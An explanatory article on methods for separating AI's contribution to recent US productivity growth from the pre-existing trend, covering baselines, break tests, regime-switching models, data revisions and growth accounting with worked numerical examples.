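# How Much of Recent Productivity Growth Is Due to AI? Methods for Separating AI's Contribution from the Pre-existing Trend

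## What it means to attribute productivity growth to AI

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy produces to what it uses to produce it. Over the long run, its growth limits how fast living standards can rise, so central bankers and budget forecasters watch it closely. In the United States, output per hour of work has grown faster in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s. During much of that time, businesses have spent heavily on artificial intelligence (AI), and many people have started using chatbots, coding assistants and similar tools at work.

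To credit AI with any part of the recent pickup in productivity growth, economists have to estimate how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Nobody can observe that rate, and the estimates differ a good deal. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, wrote in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that most economy-wide studies had so far found limited evidence of a significant AI effect.

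### Labor productivity, total factor productivity and capital deepening

Labor productivity is real (inflation-adjusted) output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures, calculates it in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked by employees, owners and unpaid family workers. Output per hour rises when people find better ways of working and when their employers buy them better machines.

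Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, where capital includes buildings, equipment, software and the results of past research. It is meant to exclude gains that come from adding capital. To combine these inputs, the Bureau weights each by its share of total costs, as it explains in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

Suppose a firm made 1,000 chairs last year in 500 hours of work. This year its output rises 3 percent, its hours rise 1 percent and its stock of machines and software rises 4 percent. It now makes 1,030 chairs in 505 hours, or 2.04 an hour instead of 2.00, so labor productivity has risen about 2 percent (3 minus 1). If labor makes up two-thirds of the firm's costs and capital one-third, combined inputs have grown 2 percent (two-thirds of 1 percent plus one-third of 4 percent), so TFP has grown 1 percent (3 minus 2).

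The remaining 1 percentage point of labor productivity growth comes from capital deepening, meaning growth in capital per hour worked. The firm's capital grew 3 percent faster than its hours, and capital has a weight of one-third, so capital deepening contributes 1 point. Growth accounting applies the same arithmetic to the whole economy, with an extra term for changes in the make-up of the workforce.

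TFP growth is a residual, the output growth left over after subtracting the contribution of measured inputs, so it reflects more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms alongside technological change. TFP also moves with the business cycle. If the chair maker's staff were idle for half of last year because orders were low, TFP would jump when orders recovered, even though the firm made chairs the same way as before. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a version of TFP that removes changes in utilization, which is how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment.

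### The official averages

Labor productivity in the nonfarm business sector grew 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 through the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sector excludes farms, general government, households and nonprofits. Productivity grew 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle, from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and has grown an average of 2.2 percent a year since early 1947.

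Against the 2010s, then, there is an acceleration of 0.8 points to explain. Against the whole postwar record there is almost nothing. The Bureau's annual series, which covers a slightly narrower sector and stops at 2025, shows the same thing cycle by cycle:

| Period | Labor productivity, percent a year | TFP, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
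| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The unusual period in this table is 2007–2019, when productivity grew slowly. Recent growth has been about as fast as in the 1990s as a whole and slower than in 2000–2007, and both periods came before generative AI chatbots. A rate of 2.2 or 2.3 percent is therefore not by itself evidence of anything new. AI may still have contributed, since the slow growth of the 2010s might well have continued without it.

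Manufacturing productivity growth has barely increased. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it has been 0.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and an average of 2.0 percent since 1987. The Bureau measures manufacturing output differently, so the manufacturing and national rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter much. The rise in national productivity growth therefore came mostly from outside manufacturing. AI could be a cause, because its heaviest users are in information, finance and professional services, but so could anything else that changed in the service economy after the pandemic.

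### Attribution as a subtraction

Every claim about AI's share of productivity growth has the same form:

AI's contribution = observed growth − counterfactual growth

AI's contribution to productivity growth is actual growth minus the counterfactual, which is what growth would have been if AI had not been available and other conditions had been the same. Statisticians measure actual growth, but researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, usually by using an earlier trend as a baseline.

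The amount of productivity growth attributed to AI depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Subtracting the last cycle's official average of 1.5 percent from the observed 2.3 percent leaves 0.8 points a year for AI, while subtracting the postwar average of 2.2 percent leaves only 0.1.

Even with a well-chosen baseline, growth above it includes the effects of everything else that changed, not just AI. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson noted that the faster growth began in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. People were also changing jobs and founding businesses at unusual rates as the pandemic ebbed. Syverson thinks this timing makes it less likely that AI alone started the faster growth, though AI may well have begun to contribute since.

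Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more skeptical. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck notes that output per hour can rise through more output or fewer hours. If the chair maker kept surplus staff through a slump and later let them go, its output per hour would rise without any new technology. Luck argues that US firms have done something like this since 2022.

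These objections all lower the estimate of AI's share, but the estimate can also be too low. Luck also describes trade frictions and immigration restrictions as drags on growth. If they have slowed productivity growth, productivity without AI would have grown more slowly than its old trend, and subtracting that trend would understate AI's contribution.

Measured productivity growth is also somewhat uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, then revised it to 4.9 percent a month later. Growth in the second quarter was 2.1 percent. Mutikani (2026) noted in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, a Reuters report, that such swings are normal, and growth over the full year was 2.4 percent. But revisions also change the long-run averages. Earlier in 2026 the Bureau raised its average for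 the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because it added a new quarter and partly because it lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That 0.2-point change equals a quarter of the acceleration since the 2010s.

Larger surprises have happened before. Daly recalls that the data released in 1995 and 1996 showed no sign of faster productivity growth, and that later revisions dated the start of the acceleration to before 1995.

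### Three meanings of "AI's contribution"

Two people can agree on the baseline and still disagree about AI's contribution, because they are measuring different things.

Headlines about AI driving the economy usually refer to spending. When a company builds a data center, the construction and equipment count as investment in gross domestic product (GDP), whether or not anyone does useful work with the computers. The national accounts don't list AI investment separately, so *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, estimates it from broader categories such as software, data centers and computer equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the results. In the first quarter of 2026, AI-related investment added about 0.73 percentage points to GDP growth of 2.1 percent, after subtracting imported hardware. In the last quarter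 of 2025, it added about 0.75 points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after.

These are contributions to GDP growth and cannot be treated as contributions to productivity growth. The electricians who wire a data center add to output, but they also add to hours worked. AI spending is itself estimated, and economists can do this by extending the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and counting everything above it as AI. Soto and colleagues warn that this method becomes less reliable over time, as other trends change what investment would have been without AI.

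Once AI servers are running, they are part of the capital that people work with, and "AI's contribution" in this sense means capital deepening. More computing power per hour of work raises labor productivity but does not change total factor productivity (TFP). The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows labor productivity growing faster than utilization-adjusted TFP since 2022, which its economists take as a sign that recent gains reflect better tools for workers. That is a reasonable reading, but capital per hour also rises when hours fall. In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, capital grew 2.7 percent while hours fell 0.1 percent. Some of the deepening therefore came from the fall in hours, and much of the new capital was unrelated to AI.

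The third meaning, and probably the one most people have in mind, is that the same workers and equipment produce more because people use AI. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND primer, cites a customer service experiment in which an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 percent. If gains like this spread widely enough, they should appear in TFP.

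Sytsma instead counts these gains as labor quality, reasoning that AI makes novices perform more like experienced staff. The official statistics probably wouldn't record them there, because the Bureau's measure of labor composition tracks the age, education and sex of the workforce, and a novice with an AI assistant has the same age and schooling as before. Soto and colleagues note that AI's gains may also be misattributed between capital deepening and TFP.

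Suppose the chair maker buys an imported AI server for $100,000. Investment and imports each rise by $100,000, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. When the server is switched on, the firm has more capital per hour worked. If its designers then make better chairs in the same time, and the gain is larger than the server's cost would lead us to expect, TFP rises, possibly years after the purchase. AI's contribution at any given moment could therefore be zero under one definition and substantial under another. An opinion piece published by the IMF (2026) argues that GDP data currently err in both directions, overstating AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays and understating its wider effect by missing productivity spillovers.

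Measured productivity has lagged behind visible technology before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth surged in the late 1990s, and most economists now credit the maturing of information technology, according to Sytsma.

### A higher level or faster growth

Even if everyone agreed that AI had added 0.7 points to productivity growth last year, it would still matter a great deal whether the addition will last. If a firm gives its staff an AI assistant and they work 5 percent faster, its productivity rises to a permanently higher level, but its growth rate then returns to what it was before. For AI to raise the growth rate durably, the gains have to keep coming, because the tools keep improving, more firms find uses for them, or AI speeds up research and so leads to other inventions sooner.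 Economists call a technology with these properties, such as electricity, a general-purpose technology.

Syverson calculates that a decade of 2.2 percent annual productivity growth would leave GDP per head 7 percent higher than a decade of 1.5 percent growth would, assuming people work the same hours in both cases. The table compares these two paths with a third, on which the faster growth lasts only five years. All three start at 100.

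| Output per hour | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent a year throughout | 107.7 | 116.1 | 134.7 |
| 2.2 percent for five years, then 1.5 | 111.5 | 120.1 | 139.4 |
| 2.2 percent a year throughout | 111.5 | 124.3 | 154.5 |

The short acceleration leaves output per hour about 3.5 percent higher permanently. The lasting one leaves it 7 percent higher after ten years and nearly 15 percent higher after twenty. The two are identical for the first five years, and the pickup that began in mid-2022 has not yet lasted that long, so even a perfect estimate of AI's contribution to date would not show which path the economy is on.

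Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* argues that the statistical methods economists use to extract trends eventually adjust to a one-time gain in capacity but can lag behind a change in the trend for years.

The computer boom fell somewhere between the two. According to Syverson, labor productivity grew nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. That was too long to be a blip, but growth then slowed to about half that rate through the 2010s.

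## Choosing the baseline and detecting a change in trend

The computer boom stands out in today's data, but economists took years to agree that it had begun. Before debating the cause of the current pickup, they have to establish that the growth rate has changed and by how much, and both findings depend on the baseline.

### One year of growth against three baselines

Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.4 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's estimate for the same period a month earlier was 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The table shows the difference between each estimate and each of three earlier averages.

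| Baseline window | Average growth, percent a year | Excess, using 2.4 | Excess, using 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Since 1947 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Using the current figure, productivity growth exceeds the baseline by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the baseline chosen. That excess includes the effects of AI and everything else that changed. Using the November figure and the longest baseline, there was no excess growth.

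Economists usually prefer to average over a whole business cycle, as the Bureau does with 2007–2019, because productivity swings widely in recessions and recoveries. The 2013–2019 window leaves out the financial crisis and the rebound from it, but it is so short that a couple of unusual years can move the average. The window since 1947 is long enough to smooth out the changes in trend that economists are looking for. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), productivity grew 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996. It then grew 2.9 percent a year for a decade and 1.6 percent for the 15 years through 2022. The postwar average of 2.2 percent combines these fast and slow periods and is not close to the rate in any of them.

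Choosing a window therefore amounts to guessing how fast productivity would have grown in the 2020s without AI. Subtracting 1.5 assumes that the slow growth of the 2010s would have continued, while subtracting 2.2 assumes that growth would have recovered to its long-run average.

Estimates of recent growth vary, as do the baselines subtracted from them. Fortune (2026) reported that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7 percent, against an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade, and saw this as a sign that earlier AI investments were starting to pay off. The excess of 1.3 points is larger than any in the table, but Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* compares a current trend of 2.5 percent with one of just under 2.0 percent from 2009 to 2019, an excess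 of little more than half a point.

Subtracting a baseline from a single year's growth is also unreliable, because one quarter can account for much of that growth. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a May 2026 speech by St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026), gave annual rates of 1.6 percent for the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The rate for the second quarter was 2.1 percent, so the three quarters averaged 1.5 percent, the same as the previous cycle. The rate for the third quarter was 4.9 percent, and that quarter supplied about half of the year's growth.

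Some economists extend the old trend as a line and measure how far productivity has risen above it. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in a Kansas City Fed bulletin, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, that output per hour has been notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. The line has the same weakness as the average, because its slope depends on the years used to fit it, and any error in the slope accumulates over time. A slope that is half a percentage point a year too low produces a gap of 2 percent after four years, even if productivity growth hasn't changed.

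Pandemic years make especially poor endpoints. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) describes research showing that official data substantially overstated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2020 and understated it in the third. Lockdowns had shifted the mix of industries away from restaurants and hotels and toward information technology and finance, where output per hour is higher.

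### Tests for a break

Economists use a break test to check whether average growth changed after some date by more than chance would usually produce. If the date is fixed beforehand, for example by the passage of a law, the usual threshold is a difference of about two standard errors. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the truth through chance alone.

Economists don't know in advance when productivity growth changed, so they have to test every plausible date and keep the one with the largest difference in growth before and after. Searching many dates makes it more likely that a large difference will appear by chance, so the threshold for statistical significance has to rise to roughly three standard errors. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews tests of this kind and methods for estimating the date of a break, and applies them to US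 durable-goods manufacturing.

Tests for a change in trend work badly near the end of the data. Average growth over a few quarters is very noisy, so economists commonly exclude possible break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. In a series that starts in 1947, the last 15 percent is about 12 years, so a standard test on the full series would exclude mid-2022. Starting the series in 2007 would make that date eligible but leave only one earlier business cycle for comparison.

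Breaks in trend become easier to date as the years pass. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, cites two 2014 studies that found a slowdown of 0.4 points around 2006.

### How a regime-switching model works

A break test allows growth to change by any amount, whereas a regime-switching model assumes that growth alternates between two average rates, one slow and one fast. Economists use the data to estimate both rates and the probability that the economy is now in the fast-growth state.

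The Cleveland Fed's model uses labor productivity growth rates of 1.3 and 3.0 percent. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) estimates rates of 0.6 and 2.0 percent for TFP and an average regime length of about 15 years. That length implies a chance of about one in 15 that the economy switches regimes in any given year, known as the transition probability.

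A simplified example shows how the estimate changes as data arrive. It uses the Cleveland Fed's two rates and assumes a one-in-15 chance of switching each year in either direction. It also assumes that actual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation (the typical size of the yearly swings) of 1.5 points, and that last year an economist put the chance of the fast state at 10 percent.

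That chance changes before a new figure comes in, because the economy may have switched between slow and fast productivity growth in the meantime. There is a 9.3 percent chance that growth was fast and stayed fast (10 percent times 14/15), and a 6 percent chance that it was slow and has just sped up (90 percent times 1/15). The total chance that growth is now fast is about 15 percent.

Measured growth for the year is 2.4 percent, a little below what the fast state normally produces and somewhat above what the slow state does. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, growth at that rate is about 1.2 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises the probability of being in the fast state from 15 to 18 percent. Growth of 4 percent would have raised it to 42 percent, and growth of 1.3 percent would have cut it to 9 percent.

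A year of 2.4 percent growth moves the estimate so little because it is close to 2.15, the midpoint between the two rates, where a result is equally likely in either state. US productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent since late 2019, so most of the recent evidence falls where a model with these two rates has the most trouble telling the states apart. If AI has raised the trend to about 2.2 percent, neither state describes the economy, and a probability near one-half may be the closest the model can come to representing that rate.

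The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich, who developed the approach used at the Cleveland Fed, combine productivity data with data on real wages and on consumption relative to hours worked. Both tend to grow in line with productivity over long periods, so they help to separate a change in trend from a temporary swing. Foerster and his colleagues instead estimate their model from a single productivity series at a time.

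### Probabilities for 2024 to 2026

| Source | Data | Quarter | Probability of the fast state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | Labor productivity, wages, consumption | Q3 2024 | 41% |
| San Francisco Fed | Labor productivity | Q4 2025 | 57% |
| San Francisco Fed | TFP adjusted for utilization | Q4 2025 | 21% |
| St. Louis Fed staff | Kahn and Rich's approach | Q1 2026 | 25% |

The San Francisco Fed published its two estimates in May 2026, and Musalem reported the St. Louis figure two days later. The estimates differ enough that a reader could pick one to support almost any view. The 57 percent figure uses only labor productivity, which, unlike TFP, includes capital deepening. The St. Louis estimate also includes the weak first quarter of 2026, and the wage and consumption data may lower it further. All four estimates predate the quarter of 4.9 percent growth, which would probably raise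 them.

Whichever figure is right, it gives only the probability that growth has shifted, not the cause. The estimate would be the same 57 percent if new business formation had caused the speedup.

The San Francisco Fed also checked how its model would have performed during the computer boom. With today's data, the model gives a high probability of fast growth for the mid-1990s, partly because the data include the strong years that followed. When the bank's economists reran it with data ending in 1997, the probabilities for 1996 and 1997 rose. Labor productivity gave a stronger signal than TFP, as it does now, but neither measure made fast growth certain. The bank takes this resemblance as a reason for cautious optimism. That seems fair, but the comparison rests on one episode, which economists chose because it ended in a boom.

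That comparison leaves out false alarms. According to the Cleveland Fed, the probability also rose in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, but no clear acceleration followed, and several early signals around recessions turned out to be false. The model did better at detecting true changes. The bank's economists found that, using only the data available at each date, it would have detected the 1997 speedup and the 2005 slowdown within about two years.

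### Forecasts from before AI as baselines

Instead of a fixed average, the baseline can be a forecast made before generative AI spread. Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman used data ending in 2019 to forecast TFP growth in 2025. They expected 0.6 percent if slow growth continued, but saw about a 40 percent chance that the economy would have moved into a fast-growth state by then. Weighting the two possibilities gave a forecast of 1.1 percent.

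The same odds can supply a baseline for labor productivity growth, though only a rough one because they come from TFP. A 60 percent chance of 1.3 percent growth and a 40 percent chance of 3.0 percent average out to 2.0 percent, which leaves an excess of 0.4 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Subtracting only the slow rate of 1.3 percent would attribute to AI any speedup that would have happened anyway.

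Surveys are another source of baselines. Kishor (2026), in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, examined the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists to forecast average productivity growth over the next ten years. The median forecast rose from 1.3 percent in February 2023, the first survey after ChatGPT's release, to 1.8 percent by early 2026. The 2023 median looks like a convenient counterfactual, since forecasters evidently expected little from AI then.

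Kishor finds, however, that forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss turning points. From 1992 to 1998 the median forecast stayed at 1.5 percent, but growth over the following decade was between 2.1 and 2.7 percent. By 2004 forecasters had raised it to 2.5 percent, and growth then fell to 1.3 percent. These misses reached 1.2 points in either direction, which is more than the 1.1 points that the 2023 forecast would leave to be explained by AI today.

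### How long a one-point rise takes to stand out

Even a large change in trend is hard to see in noisy data. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that each year's variation is independent of the last, and that economists know the old trend exactly. The average of *n* years then has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*. A rise of one point reaches two standard errors when

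1 = 2 × 1.5/√*n*

so √*n* is 3, and *n* is 9 years. The same formula gives the time for other changes.

| Rise in trend growth, points | Years until it equals two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 1 |

The current pickup has lasted a little over four years. Over a period that long, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, the same size as the rise from 1.5 to 2.2 percent that Syverson calculates. A pickup of this size could therefore easily arise by chance, with no change in trend.

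Nine years is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to detect a one-point rise. Chance will push the measured average below the true one about half the time, and in those cases the economist would not detect the rise within nine years. A four-in-five chance of detecting it takes about 18 years. The nine-year estimate also assumes that the old trend is known exactly. If the economist has to estimate that trend from the 12 years between 2007 and 2019, the nine years become 36.

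Other assumptions shorten the wait. If the yearly standard deviation were only 1.0, which is plausible for a stretch without recessions, a one-point rise would reach two standard errors in four years. Kahn and Rich's model can detect a change within two years because it also uses wages and consumption, and because it assumes that a change in trend means a jump of 1.7 points. This is a strong assumption, and if AI's effect is smaller, the model's speed in past episodes is a poor guide to how quickly it would detect that effect.

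### Revisions

The analysis above treats the published figures as correct, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises them. When it raised third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, new output data accounted for 1.2 points of the increase. The revision moved the result in the table of baselines from slightly below the postwar average to slightly above it. Revisions can also lower growth, as when the Bureau cut third-quarter manufacturing productivity growth from 0.3 to −0.5 percent in the same release.

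Data revisions can change the regime probabilities as much as new quarters can. In August 2024 the Cleveland Fed's model still indicated slow growth, despite strong figures for 2023. That September, government statisticians revised the national accounts back to 2018. The revision raised average productivity growth since late 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points a year, but it raised growth in consumption and hourly compensation by more. With the revised data and one more quarter, the probability of fast growth reached 41 percent, and much of the new evidence concerned earlier years.

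The largest example is from the 1990s. Kishor notes that statisticians first put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent, then raised it to 2.7 percent over years of revisions, after collecting new data on hours and beginning to count software as investment instead of a running cost. The 1.9-point revision is larger than the gap between the slow and fast growth rates in the Cleveland Fed's model, so an economist using the data available in 1997 would have missed the boom even with a perfect statistical method.

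Today's figures need not also be too low. Statisticians now record software investment, so that correction cannot happen again, though other AI-related spending may still go unrecorded.

### The timing argument

Even a confirmed change in trend would not show what caused it. The most common argument against AI as the cause, made by Syverson, is that the pickup began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out that November.

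Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far, and that the pickup likely reflects factors that predated the spread of generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

The dates are good evidence of what started the pickup, but much weaker evidence of what is keeping it going. Syverson notes in the Economic Innovation Group paper that by 2025, AI infrastructure spending was large enough to show up in national investment statistics, and business use of AI was growing faster.

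Several of the other possible causes should fade. The Cleveland Fed lists the easing of pandemic supply-chain disruptions, which can only happen once, and efficiency gains from remote work, which it also expects to be temporary. Luck, writing for CSIS, describes the dismissal of surplus staff, which cannot continue indefinitely either. If these gains have run out and growth has not slowed, something must have replaced them.

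A made-up example shows how AI could do this without leaving a trace in the total.

| Year | Underlying trend | Recovery from the pandemic | AI | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 2026 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

By 2026 AI accounts for the entire excess, but an economist who saw only the last column would find one change in trend, date it to before AI came into wide use, and rule AI out.

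Such a smooth handover would be a coincidence, which counts against this explanation. But yearly noise of 1.5 points could have hidden an uneven one, in which growth fell by half a point in 2024 and recovered in 2025. Syverson adds that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts, because temporary factors become less able to explain it. Musalem attributes the recovery so far to automation and capital deepening, and thinks growth from those sources is less likely to be very persistent.

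### When the old trend would have slowed

The made-up example assumes that the underlying trend stays at 1.5 percent, but it might not have. If the trend would have fallen to 1.0 percent without AI, and AI added 0.5 percentage points, measured growth would still be 1.5 percent, as in the previous cycle. Every method based on the old trend would then put AI's contribution at zero, and every test for a break would correctly find none.

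Trends can fall without warning, as in the slowdown after the computer boom, which came just as forecasters were raising their expectations. Musalem describes one way growth can fall gradually. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its prices fall, and workers and spending often move to industries where productivity rises slowly. If an industry growing 3 percent a year makes up 40 percent of the economy and the rest grows 0.5 percent, total growth is 1.5 percent. If the fast industry shrinks to 30 percent, total growth falls to 1.25 percent, even though neither part's growth has slowed. Musalem raises this as a limit on AI's effect, but the same shift could have been lowering the trend before AI arrived.

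Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, observe that AI investment has surged since late 2022 while TFP growth has stayed near its historical average. They see this as consistent with the early phase of a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend on training and reorganization before the benefits appear in the statistics. TFP growth would also look steady if AI's gains were already offsetting a decline in the underlying trend, or if AI had not yet done much for productivity.

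The aggregate series alone cannot separate these explanations because it shows only their combined effect. Anyone who claims that AI is offsetting a decline in the underlying trend has to identify what is causing the decline and measure it with other data, such as figures on trade, immigration or the mix of industries. Otherwise, the claim is compatible with any growth rate.

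## Growth accounting: splitting growth into labor, capital and a residual

Growth accounting uses data on how much capital people work with, how skilled they are, and how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, none of which a productivity series includes. Economists estimate how much each of these added to growth in output per hour and subtract it, leaving a residual that includes any improvement in technology. Economists used this method in the late 1990s to find the source of the computer boom, and several have now applied it to the current pickup in productivity growth.

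### Deriving the formula

Suppose output (Y) depends on the stock of capital (K), hours worked (H), the average quality of those hours (Q) and the state of technology (A). Statisticians can measure capital, hours and, roughly, quality. *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald, 2014) adds two variables they can't observe directly, the number of hours a week the capital runs (Z) and the effort people put into each hour (E).

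To combine these, economists need to know how much output rises when one input grows. In a competitive market, a firm keeps adding an input until the last unit brings in just as much as it costs. It follows that if capital receives 40 percent of the economy's income, 1 percent more capital raises output by about 0.4 percent, and 1 percent more labor raises it by about 0.6 percent. With capital's share written as s,

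growth of Y = s × (growth of K + growth of Z) + (1 − s) × (growth of H + growth of Q + growth of E) + growth of A

Subtracting the growth of H from both sides gives growth in output per hour. Because s and 1 − s add up to 1, the subtraction removes hours from the labor term and turns capital into capital per hour:

growth of Y/H = s × growth of K/H + (1 − s) × growth of Q + growth of U + growth of A

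U is utilization, which combines Z and E using the same weights, s and 1 − s. The first term is capital deepening and the last is the residual.

The labor quality term matters most in recessions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each demographic group's hours by the group's share of total wages. In 2020 its index of labor quality jumped 2.8 percent, because younger and less-educated people were more likely to lose their jobs. Without this term, the loss of low-paid jobs would have looked like an advance in technology.

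The Bureau's figures for the last two full years illustrate the formula. They don't separate utilization, so their TFP line combines U and A.

| Contribution to growth, percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labor quality | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labor productivity, percent | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The parts don't add up exactly to the totals because of rounding. Capital per hour grew 2.3 percent in 2025 and contributed 0.9 points, so capital's share was about 0.4. TFP growth fell by almost half from 2024 to 2025, which accounts for most of the slowdown in labor productivity. Businesses were using more AI in 2025 than in 2024, so if AI was raising TFP growth, something else was lowering it by more.

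### A separate term for AI capital

The official accounts have no line for AI. As Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, explain, AI capital is spread across existing categories such as software, computing equipment and data. If economists could pull it out, the capital term would split in two:

s × growth of K/H = s(AI) × growth of AI capital per hour + s(other) × growth of other capital per hour

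The difficulty is finding s(AI), the share of national income that AI capital earns. A company that owns its servers pays itself no rent, so economists have to work out what the rent would be. They use a formula that the economist Dale Jorgenson published in 1963:

annual rent per dollar of equipment = required return + depreciation − growth in the equipment's price

Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year, AI servers lose 20 percent of their value each year to wear and obsolescence, and the price of new servers falls 10 percent a year. The falling price is a further loss to the owner, so the rent is 10 + 20 + 10, or 40 cents a year for each dollar of servers. An office building that depreciates 2 percent a year while its price rises 2 percent needs to earn only 10 cents per dollar. Growth accounting therefore gives a dollar of AI servers four times the weight of a dollar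 of office space.

The next table applies this to an imaginary economy with output of $20 trillion and $500 billion of AI capital. That capital earns 40 percent, or $200 billion, which is 1 percent of national income. All the numbers in the table are made up.

| Component | Income share, percent | Growth, percent | Contribution, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital per hour | 1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Other capital per hour | 39 | 1 | 0.4 |
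| Labor quality | 60 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Utilization | | | 0.5 |
| Residual | | | 0.9 |
| Output per hour | | | 2.5 |

AI capital earns 1% of income but contributes about a sixth of productivity growth because it is growing so fast. If AI tools also help people produce more than the equipment's rental cost implies, growth accounting includes the extra output in the residual, along with the effects of every other innovation.

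The accuracy of AI's estimated contribution depends on the rent. If server prices fell 30 percent a year instead of 10, the rent would be 60 cents, AI's income share 1.5 percent and its contribution 0.6 points, and the residual would shrink to about 0.7. Bontadini and colleagues argue that official price indexes miss much of the improvement in what AI services can do. If so, AI capital has grown faster than the statistics show, and the estimate of its contribution is too low.

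The formula also assumes that AI equipment earns an ordinary return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics applies one rate of return to all the assets in an industry. If a company builds a data center and then struggles to fill it, the building and servers still count toward capital's contribution as if they earned that rate, and the shortfall lowers TFP. If the servers earn far more than that rate, the excess raises TFP.

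No official source publishes an AI term, but a joint account of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP, gives a sense of how large it could have been. According to BEA (2026), these were the average contributions to growth in the whole economy's output:

| Percentage points a year | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications equipment | 0.24 | 0.10 |
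| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Research and development | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Other capital | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Labor | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Computers, communications equipment and software together contributed about 0.4 points a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than before. AI was only part of that, so AI capital can't have added much through 2024 unless AI spending was counted mainly as research or buildings. The table ends before the largest data center spending, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has figures for 2025, but they use six broad asset types instead of the usual 90 or so, and none of the six isolates computers or software.

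### How Fernald removes utilization

Official TFP growth was 3.9 percent in 2021 and −1.1 percent in 2022, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The swing more likely reflects firms working their staff and equipment harder as the economy reopened and then easing off than a change in technology, which doesn't leap ahead one year and go backward the next.

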